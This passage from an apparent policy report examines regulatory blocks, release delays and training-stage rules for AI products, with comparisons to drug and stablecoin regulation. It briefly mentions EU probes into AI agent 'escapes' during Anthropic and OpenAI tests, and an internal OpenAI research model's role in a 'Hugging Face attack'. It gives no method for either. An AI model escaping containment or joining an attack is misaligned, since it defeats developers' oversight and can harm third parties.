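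In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office had publicly used only the mildest of them and had announced no evaluations, requests for measures or fines.

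The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic also face a legal difficulty, because the AI Act exempts some research activities and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That seems reasonable, because the duties for models with systemic risk cover risks that arise from development as well as from sale. But such a finding would concern how the companies run their tests, and it would not automatically give the Commission a reason to withdraw a product from the market.

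### ChatGPT in Italy

The best-studied block of an AI product is Italy's block of ChatGPT, which began at the end of March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched it. On 20 March a fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March the president of the Garante, the Italian data protection authority, issued an urgent order under Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets a regulator limit a company's use of personal data.

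The order covered much more than the fault. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages, although OpenAI offered the service only to people over 13. The regulator also saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the model.

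OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy and told the Garante that it was ready to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Garante did not tell internet providers to cut off the site. On 11 April the regulator offered to suspend its order if OpenAI adopted a list of measures by 30 April, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* announcement.

OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April, after four weeks. By then it had published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data and a form that let Europeans object to training on their data. Existing users in Italy had to confirm that they were adults, or were over 13 and had a parent's consent, and new users had to give a date of birth. OpenAI said it could not yet correct the model's false statements about people, but offered to delete such information on request.

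Most of these changes were to the service around the model. The largest complaint, that OpenAI had no right to train on the data, was still unresolved. OpenAI now relied on "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The Garante let the service return but continued to investigate.

Italy's privacy regulator reached its decision in November 2024 and announced a €15 million fine the next month. It had concluded that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's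 AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court held that Italy had no jurisdiction over the company. The ruling therefore did not decide whether the conduct that led to the block was lawful.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured how the block on ChatGPT affected programmers in Italy. They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of the recovery may have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT.

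A fall of half seems too large to come from losing the tool alone, because ChatGPT was new and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. The time people spent looking for a way around the block probably explains part of the fall.

The same economists' follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), supports that caution. It used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users to measure the quantity and quality of their code. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Together, the studies provide evidence that the block disrupted work, but not that it made programmers in general less productive. The block ended after a month, so neither study could measure the effects of a longer one.

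### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante used the same urgent power against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. This time the company did not negotiate. When the regulator asked what data the company collected and where it kept them, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator found the answer wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before.

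The order had no end date, and DeepSeek did not offer changes to have it lifted. People who had already installed the app could reportedly keep using it. In a separate case, Italy's competition authority closed an inquiry in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can give false answers. This was presumably a much easier concession than accepting European privacy law.

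In South Korea, DeepSeek agreed within weeks to suspend its app while officials examined it. The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the country's privacy act, had recommended the suspension. From 15 February 2025, nobody could download the app from Korean app stores. Existing users kept it and the website stayed open, so the measure mainly stopped the service from gaining new users.

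In April the Korean regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text that users typed into the chatbot to Volcano Engine, a firm linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending the text on 10 April. It also let users opt out of having their conversations used for training and revised its privacy policy for Korea. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days. The regulator still wanted DeepSeek to make further corrections, including destroying the text it had already transferred.

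### Grok in south-east Asia and the EU

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Many of the images appeared on X, Musk's social network. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January under its rules against prohibited online content. Malaysia blocked it a day later under its communications law, after warning X and finding the response insufficient. The Philippines announced a block the following week, mainly to protect children.

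X had already limited image generation on the network to paying users. In mid-January it said that Grok would also stop editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Philippines restored access on 21 January, less than a week after blocking Grok, when the company promised to remove the tools at issue. Malaysia ended its block on 23 January, after 12 days. Indonesia ended its block on 1 February, after 22 days, and warned that it would block Grok again if the violations resumed.

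The three blocks probably added to the pressure on X, but the company might well have made the same changes without them. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, California's Attorney General opened another two days later, and the company faced public anger in most of its main markets. Users in the blocked countries could still find ways to reach Grok.

The EU left Grok on the market while it investigated. In January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X over the images under the Digital Services Act, as Help Net Security reported. The act governs online platforms and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission must show that X failed to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its network, which takes far longer than blocking a website.

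The EU has since regulated more directly. From 2 December 2026 the AI Act bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs. No company may sell or use such a system in the EU, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. Small app makers are hard to find and easy to replace, so pressure on app stores may remove more of these products than fining their developers. The Commission is still consulting on how the ban applies in practice.

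### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest loss of access to an AI product in 2026 came from a US export-control order of 12 June, which barred people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company that sells access over the internet seldom knows its users' nationality, and the order led to a worldwide shutdown of both models, including for American customers. The government lifted the order about 18 days later.

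The interruption was similar in length to the Italian and Indonesian blocks, but the directive was a national security measure, so Anthropic had no breach to correct. The case shows that a government can take a frontier model offline almost immediately if it has the legal power and is willing to use it. The slow pace of the AI Act therefore looks more like a choice about procedure than a technical limit.

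### Maize and stablecoins

Older regimes offer two cases in which the product did not return quickly with a few changes.

The Swiss company Syngenta developed MIR162, a genetically modified maize that resists certain insects. US regulators cleared it in 2010, and Syngenta began selling the seed to American farmers while its application in China was pending. Chinese inspectors found the unapproved maize in American shipments in November 2013 and rejected more than a million tonnes before China approved MIR162 in December 2014.

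Losing the Chinese market initially hurt others more than Syngenta. Grain from many farms mixes in silos and ships, so American farmers who had never planted MIR162 also lost Chinese customers. A grain industry association estimated the losses at up to $2.9 billion. Syngenta denied responsibility and pointed to large harvests, which also pushed prices down. It eventually agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims by farmers and grain companies.

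The block ended because China approved the same maize it had been rejecting, so a product's return to a market does not prove that anyone made it safer. The case also suggests that lawsuits from injured third parties can cost a company more than a regulator's fine. If the EU withdrew a general-purpose model, a business that had built a product on it could suffer similar losses, and whether it could recover them would depend on its contract.

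Tether chose to stay out of the EU market rather than comply with its rules. The company issues USDT, a stablecoin, or crypto-asset designed to keep the value of one US dollar. Since mid-2024, the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has required issuers of such coins to hold a European licence. The largest issuers must also keep at least 60% of their reserves as bank deposits. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, argued that the deposit rule would make USDT riskier because a bank can fail, and the company did not apply for a licence.

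In January 2025 the EU's securities authority told crypto exchanges to stop offering unlicensed stablecoins by the end of March. Coinbase had already dropped the stablecoin USDT for its European customers, and Crypto.com, Kraken and Binance followed. Customers could generally still hold or convert the coins they owned, and rival issuers with a licence faced less competition.

The value of Tether's USDT in circulation kept growing, from about $140 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $180 billion by the end of the year. The European market was evidently not important enough to make Tether change how it held its reserves elsewhere. The rule worked as a condition for selling in the EU, but had little visible effect on the project as a whole.

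### Compliance or a bargain?

Five of the six blocks of AI products under privacy or communications law ended within three months, each after the developer promised or made changes.

| Product and place | Length | What the developer offered | Was the change checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | 4 weeks | Privacy information, a right to object, age questions | Partly. The regulator reviewed the measures and continued its investigation |
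| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | No end date | Nothing to the privacy regulator | There was no agreed change to check |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | 72 days, new downloads only | An end to some data transfers, a new privacy policy | Partly. The regulator published findings first, but wanted more corrections |
| Grok, Philippines, 2026 | Under a week | Removal of image-editing tools | No published test before access returned |
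| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | 12 days | New safeguards | The regulator said they were in place |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | 22 days | Written commitments | Access returned on condition of further monitoring |

The pattern is weaker than it appears from the count of five out of six. Three of the blocks concern the same product in the same month, and the company answered them with largely the same changes, which leaves three separate episodes in which a developer gave way. Famous cases are also easier to find, and a small foreign app that disappeared from a country for good would probably attract little attention.

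The results seem to depend more on how demanding the required change is than on how severe the block is. Adding an age question or a privacy form costs a company like OpenAI very little compared with losing Italy. Tether and DeepSeek both stayed out. Tether would have had to move a large part of its reserves, and DeepSeek, in the Italian privacy case, would have had to accept that a foreign law governed its entire service. The deterrence formula, which compares lost sales with the cost of compliance, predicts this pattern. A short block is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a regulator demanded something expensive, such as retraining a frontier model.

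These developers complied only if they met their legal duties. An authority can also restore access through a bargain, in which the developer takes certain steps and the rest of the dispute is left for later. The Italian settlement of April 2023 was largely a bargain, because the regulator, the Garante, readmitted ChatGPT without deciding whether its training had been lawful, and later concluded that it had not been. The Garante did check at least one of its demands, and its 2024 decision also penalised OpenAI for failing to carry out a public information campaign as ordered. But that finding came more than a year after ChatGPT had returned, and a court in Rome later overturned it along with the rest of the decision.

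DeepSeek came closest to complying in South Korea. The regulator there investigated, named the illegal transfers and obtained at least some corrections before downloads resumed, though DeepSeek still had more changes to make when it returned.

The Grok settlements look weakest. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the chatbot after X announced its new limits, and found that it still often produced sexualised images of real people, even when told that the person had not consented. The tests were not done in the three countries that had blocked Grok, where the safeguards may have been stricter. But they show that a company's announcement is not enough evidence that a model has changed. A regulator can check that a website asks users their age by opening it, but to judge a safeguard inside a model, it has to try many different requests and repeat the work after each update.

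A bargain can still improve safety. Within a month, Italian users gained a way to object to the use of their data, while the underlying case took the Garante and the court three years and ended in a ruling on jurisdiction. If the Garante had kept ChatGPT offline until every question was settled, Italians would have lost official access to a useful product for a long time, and many would have used it anyway.

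The AI Act at least makes such bargains enforceable. Commitments that the Commission has made binding are harder to abandon than a letter to a ministry, and the Commission's right to inspect a model's weights and internal systems goes much further than any power the authorities in these cases are known to have used. The main weakness is likely to be staffing. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In November 2026, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament warned in an open letter that the strictest duties still rely on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims and to use the full range of sanctions, up to removal from the market.

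## Delayed releases

A rule can also postpone a product's launch. A release delay is the time between the date a finished product would have reached a market without the rule and the date it does. This definition excludes orders to withdraw a product already on sale and the time a company spends finishing a model that isn't ready.

Nobody can observe when a model would have been released without a regulation. A company that launches in Europe in December may say that the law prevented an October launch, but it has an interest in saying so and may not know. Researchers therefore compare release dates across countries. If a model is released in the United States in March and in Europe in May, they use March as an estimate of when it would have been released in Europe without European rules.

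Comparing release dates in Europe and the United States overstates the delay caused by regulation if the company would have launched at home first anyway, for example because it was short of servers or had not tested the product in other languages. It understates the delay if a rule holds up the launch everywhere. If a developer spends a month on tests that only European law requires and then releases its model worldwide on a single day, users everywhere wait an extra month, but the gap between the European and American release dates is zero.

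### Why products arrive late

The most obvious cause of delay is a regulator's review, when a company with a finished product has to wait for permission to release it. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws in California and New York require approval before release, but China's rules often do. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI have required many services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before launch. In Europe, privacy regulators have sometimes had a similar effect. Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts when Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected that the plan violated the GDPR, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

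A company may also need time to prepare for a rule before officials check compliance. European users, for example, waited for ChatGPT's Advanced Voice mode, which lets people talk to the chatbot. According to a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Finally, Europe can use ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode without a VPN*, such waits are common practice, to make sure a feature "aligns with local requirements".

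Finally, a company can launch elsewhere first, or not launch in a market at all. In 2024 Meta, citing unpredictable regulation, withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images as well as text. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* pointed out that Meta still planned to release it in Britain, where data protection law is similar. No authority had told Meta to wait, but the company apparently judged that the legal risk in the EU was greater than the benefit of launching there.

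Preparing to comply with a rule delays a developer's release. A developer that plans to ignore the rule can launch in the regulated market on the same day as elsewhere, provided the rule doesn't require prior approval. This seems to have happened with the AI Act's duty to publish a summary of a model's training data, which has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU five days later, and Google released Gemini 3 there in November. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Open Future complained that both companies had published only very brief descriptions of their data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* showed that the problem was still widespread when enforcement began, a year after the duty took effect.

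Under the AI Act, a non-compliant project may reach customers sooner than a compliant one, at least until the AI Office acts. A regime that requires approval before sale, like the one for drugs, delays the non-compliant product instead.

### A count of 375 releases

The most thorough attempt to measure these delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

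One study found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Roughly nine in ten models therefore reached Europeans at the same time as Americans.

The study also counts 68 delays and non-releases. This total fits the percentages if a model that was late in both places counts twice. Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which makes 67, and rounding explains the difference of one. Many of the models that were late in Britain were presumably late in the EU too, so the number of different models affected must be lower than 68.

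GovAI's researchers attributed 56 of the 68 late or missing releases (82%) mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The other three may have had no clear main cause. But 375 models and two markets make 750 possible cases, and regulation was the main reason for a delay or non-release in only 7.5% of them.

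Meta had the worst record, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays were unusual for the best models. The UK never had to wait for the model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking that combines many tests. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024. That delay affected only the web app, and European developers could build the model into their own products from the day of the American launch.

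Delays also became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public releases in either market. The researchers suggest that the companies may have built up their legal departments and gained more reason to sell everywhere, while regulators had clarified how privacy law applies to language models.

Most regulatory delays came from data protection law, especially the question of whether a company may train a model on personal data. Images, audio and live video caused more trouble than text. For example, ChatGPT's video and screen sharing started in the United States in December 2024 and reached the EU later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unlocks video and screen sharing for ChatGPT in Europe*.

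The EU had more delays than the UK, but Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, so the wording of the law can't easily explain the difference. GovAI's researchers think the reason is that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Italy's sudden block of ChatGPT in 2023 must have made enforcement seem like a real risk. If the researchers are right, regulators could shorten some delays by answering companies' questions sooner, without weakening the law.

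The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. This finding offers the Act only limited support, because its duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, noted the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later.

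The study also has not gone through formal peer review, and it describes its judgements about causes as tentative. It relies on public sources, often statements by the companies themselves. A company that delays a product has several reasons to blame the law, including that it may want the law changed. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, noted that Apple had blamed the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI the AI Act and Meta the GDPR. Each company may have been right about its own product, but outsiders cannot easily check.

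The percentages also count a minor update the same as a major new model, and a two-week wait the same as a permanent absence. All four companies are American, so they might have launched at home first even without European rules. Because the United States is the baseline, the study can't detect a rule that delayed a model everywhere.

The study's main limitation as evidence about safety regulation is that the GDPR is a privacy law, and most of it has little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The study shows that legal uncertainty can delay AI products, but it contains few if any delays caused by a safety rule.

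### Delays since August 2026

Several prominent AI products have reached Europe late since the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) named Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots as products that had launched in the United States but were still largely unavailable in the EU in mid-October. All three are AI assistants, which GovAI's count of language models might not have included.

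Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June and said that it would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals equal access. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reported Apple's objection that it would have to give any other company's assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. Apple said that the Commission had rejected its plan to introduce a solution over 18 months.

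Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answered that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, and that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". Both accounts could be accurate, because the law allows Apple to sell Siri AI only if it meets a condition. Apple has so far chosen to wait rather than meet that condition on the Commission's terms.

Siri AI's availability supports Apple's claim that the Digital Markets Act is involved in the delay. Apple released it in Britain, where the act does not apply, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. People in the EU can also use it on Macs, which the act's rules for Apple's mobile systems do not cover. A privacy problem or a general fear of European regulators would probably have affected the Mac release as well.

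Mark Gurman, a journalist who follows Apple closely, thinks the delay will last at least five months. Siri AI launched elsewhere on 14 September, so *Siri AI en Europe* calculates that it would reach Europe in February 2027 at the earliest. Gurman also suspects that Apple is using the delay to put pressure on the Commission by making European customers angry about the rules. If he is right, part of the delay is a negotiating tactic, and attributing all of it to regulation would exaggerate the law's effect.

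OpenAI's Dots, which carry out tasks on their own cloud computer, had a shorter delay. They launched on 29 September and reached Europe 64 days later, on 2 December (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI Dots*). British and Swiss users also had to wait, although neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act applies in their countries. Data protection law is a more likely cause, because it is similar across all these places. OpenAI may also have wanted to start with fewer users.

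Earlier cases show that the length of these delays varies considerably. *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) describes most of these cases. *Apple aplazaría varios meses la llegada de Siri AI* (Infobae, 2026) provides the dates for Apple Intelligence, an earlier set of AI features.

| Product | Wait in the EU | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | 18 months | Data protection law |
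| Google's AI Overviews | 9 months, and then only in eight countries | EU regulation in general |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone and iPad | About 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Dots | 64 days | No particular law |
| Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | No release date as of October 2026 | Digital Markets Act |

None of these companies seems to have blamed a delay on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Four months is a short period to judge from, and a company could have postponed a model without announcing it. But the Act lets a provider release a model first and answer questions later, so the AI Office has no obvious point at which to hold up a launch.

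Sébastien Pant of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, told Euronews that "consumers are not missing out" if companies cannot guarantee that their products respect the law. This is a fair defence of a delay when the company is still fixing a product that would have broken the law, but it is less convincing when the product was already lawful and the company waited only because nobody would confirm that.

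### The US executive order of June 2026

The US government has also begun to set up reviews of frontier models before release, though only with the developers' consent. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system with three steps:

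- A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this with a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
- If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get early access, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

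The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, who would normally receive the model before the public does, though many accounts describe the period as a review before public release. The order does not specify how long the partners should have exclusive access, so it sets no limit on the total wait for ordinary customers.

An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a still earlier version would have made the review mandatory. The final order rules this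 out, stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The 30 days of government access can overlap with a developer's own testing. A developer that already tests finished models for six weeks can give officials access for the last 30 days without changing the release date. The review causes a delay only if the developer would otherwise have given the model to partners before the 30 days ended.

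Developers may still find it difficult to refuse the voluntary system. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, those who stay out risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation. The government is also a large customer and has other ways to apply pressure. Shortly before Anthropic introduced Mythos, the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the decision.

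Little is known about how the order has affected release dates. The White House had completed the framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. There seems to be no public list of the models that have gone through the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether any launched late.

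The clearest case of federal influence on a launch came before the framework was ready. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in late June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and to have access approved customer by customer. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol by the time it disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so if the request delayed the general release at all, the delay was probably a few weeks. It is not clear whether officials made the request under the order or informally.

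OpenAI postponed the release of another model in September over security concerns, according to Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026). Without evidence that a rule caused the delay, this report treats it as voluntary, like Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in April.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait about three months for access to Mythos 5, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. Selected partners received it in June 2026, and ENISA had access by 10 September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

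This was a longer wait than the one for Claude 3 Opus, but there is no sign that European regulation caused it. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to organisations it chose, which excluded most companies and agencies worldwide. The American export-control order in June shut off access for about 18 days, so it can directly account for only about a fifth of the three months. It may also have made Anthropic more careful about foreign customers afterwards.

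GovAI's researchers concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access to AI models than European regulation. This barrier would also be hard to measure with their method, which compares public release dates. If a company gives a model only to 200 organisations, most of them American, the model has no public release date in either place.

### Drug approval and the cost of waiting

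The record of release delays is much longer in drug regulation, where no company may sell a product without permission. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that a new drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs that reached the American and British markets over the following decade. His 1973 article, *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that 77 drugs were available only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. Of the drugs available in both countries, about twice as many had reached Britain first as had reached the United States first. This difference became known as the "drug lag".

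Wardell used essentially the same method as GovAI, and his results have the same weakness, because companies may have had commercial reasons to start in Britain. But his comparison involved a real queue at a regulator, so the law is a more plausible explanation. The British system was mostly voluntary. From 1964, drug companies' trade associations agreed that members would not sell a new drug without clearance from an expert committee. No statute required this review for most of the period, but nearly everyone accepted it, and Britain still got many drugs sooner.

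Typical drug approval times in the United States roughly halved during the 1990s, after Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Companies began to pay a fee with each application, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted review deadlines, initially twelve months for most standard drugs and six for urgent ones. The extra staff probably explain much of the drop in approval times, which would mean that part of the earlier delay came from a shortage of reviewers rather than from the safety standard itself.

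Faster review was also linked to safety problems. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that approvals had begun to cluster in the weeks just before a deadline. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline had about five times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons as other drugs, and were also more likely to need a severe new warning. The withdrawal estimate was imprecise because very few drugs are ever withdrawn. FDA staff disputed some of the data and the researchers published a correction, but a larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

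This does not show that the faster system was worse for patients overall. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn had led to the loss of at most 56,000. The deadline may still have been a poor way to gain speed, because it pushed reviewers to decide by a certain date whether or not they had resolved their doubts, which hiring more reviewers did not do.

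### Reviewing software that changes every month

A shortage of reviewers at the FDA delays drugs, but under the AI Act a shortage at the AI Office means that models are released on time without being checked. A company that complains about slow regulators therefore has less to fear from an understaffed AI Office than from an understaffed FDA, unless it is waiting for an answer to a legal question.

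The finding about deadlines applies less well to the June order. American officials who test a model under the order do not have to approve or reject it, so they have no decision to rush. The 30-day limit could still do harm by ending the tests too early. If testers found a worrying ability on the 29th day, they would have no power under the order to delay the model's release while they investigated, so they would have to persuade the developer to wait.

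A delay also takes up a much larger share of an AI model's useful life than of a drug's. If a model is replaced after six months and a drug sells for 20 years, a 71-day delay takes up 39% of the model's life, while a one-year delay takes up 5% of the drug's. But people waiting for a new model can usually use an older one or a rival's, whereas a patient may have no other treatment.

Frequent releases make a full review of each one impractical. The 375 releases in GovAI's data average almost one a month for each of the four companies. If the government spent 30 days reviewing each release, one at a time, an average company would have a model under review about 350 days a year. The June order avoids this by covering only models with advanced hacking abilities. A broader system would need a similar way to decide which updates are important enough to test, which would give developers a reason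 to describe major changes as minor.

Checking a product before release is most valuable when mistakes are hard to undo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it within hours, so it may be reasonable to release the model after a short review and watch it closely. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta has done with Llama, anyone can keep a copy and the developer cannot recall it. A month of testing would be much easier to justify for such a model.

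## Slower development

A development slowdown is a fall in the pace at which a company creates new capabilities or products, regardless of when it sells them. Delaying a model's release does not necessarily cause one. If a regulator bars a laboratory from selling its newest model for six months, for example, the researchers who built it can keep working on its successor, which they have probably already started. If the successor is ready on the date the laboratory originally planned, development has not slowed.

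A ban on selling a model could even speed up research, because the laboratory could train models on chips it would otherwise need to serve customers.

Over a longer period, a rule about sales can still slow development by reducing the money available for it. In the earlier example of two invented firms, six months outside the EU market would cost the firm with $50 billion in revenue about $2.5 billion in profit, and the firm with $600 million about $30 million. If the smaller firm's next model costs $300 million to train, it has lost a tenth of that amount. The larger firm can probably borrow to cover its loss. Investors may also become cautious before any regulator acts if they think a new model could lose access to a large market. Their caution matters most for a laboratory that spends more on training than it earns.

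Compliance also takes staff and computing power away from research. An engineer who spends a month testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon can't spend that time making the next model more capable, and the tests use chips that could otherwise be used for training. The effect is smaller if the laboratory would have run the tests anyway. A law can affect development more directly by imposing duties before or during training.

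Finally, a company may cancel the project. Chappidi and Singh list a lack of regulatory guidance among the legal reasons for abandoning an AI system. A company may therefore give up because it can't find out what the law requires, even if it would have been willing to comply.

All these effects are hard to measure, because outsiders seldom know when a developer had expected to finish a model.

### Which rules reach training

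The main rules in the EU and the United States do not require developers to get safety approval before starting a training run, but some of them apply before release.

| Rule | Training | Use inside the company | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission within two weeks for models that reach the computing threshold; basic duties from the start of the main training run | Probably covered, except for pure research | Full documentation; detailed report on a model with systemic risk under the Code of Practice |
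| California SB 53 | No separate duty | Safety framework must cover it; summary of risks to the state every three months | Published report with each new model |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers need a disclosure statement on file | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| Voluntary US federal review | None | None | Government access beforehand, if the developer agrees |

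The EU's duties start earliest. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, when it learns from a huge body of data, and that the basic duties apply from then on. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the two-week deadline for telling the Commission about a model above the threshold. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and can keep training it while waiting for an answer.

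It is less clear how far the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use" but exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. A model that writes most of a laboratory's code could fit either description. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal models, along with several objections, and gives particular attention to the research exemption.

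*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI's technical report. If the research exemption applied to such models, the EU's rules would not cover some of the most capable systems in use.

The California and New York laws explicitly mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that both leave important terms undefined, such as using a model "extensively". Companies tend to change internal models continuously because no customers need a stable version, and neither law specifies which changes between quarterly summaries require a new disclosure. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but its penalties would apply only to models released outside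 the company.

These duties take some staff time but do not delay training runs, so any slowdown is probably small. A regulator that wanted to halt training would need a different power. The closest may be the Commission's right to request measures against a systemic risk, which could conceivably include a pause in training, but nobody has tested this.

### New drugs after 1962

Drug law covers much more of the development process. The 1962 US amendments required companies to prove that a new drug works and to submit a plan before testing it on people. The FDA could then change or stop the tests, so the amendments could slow the research as well as the launch.

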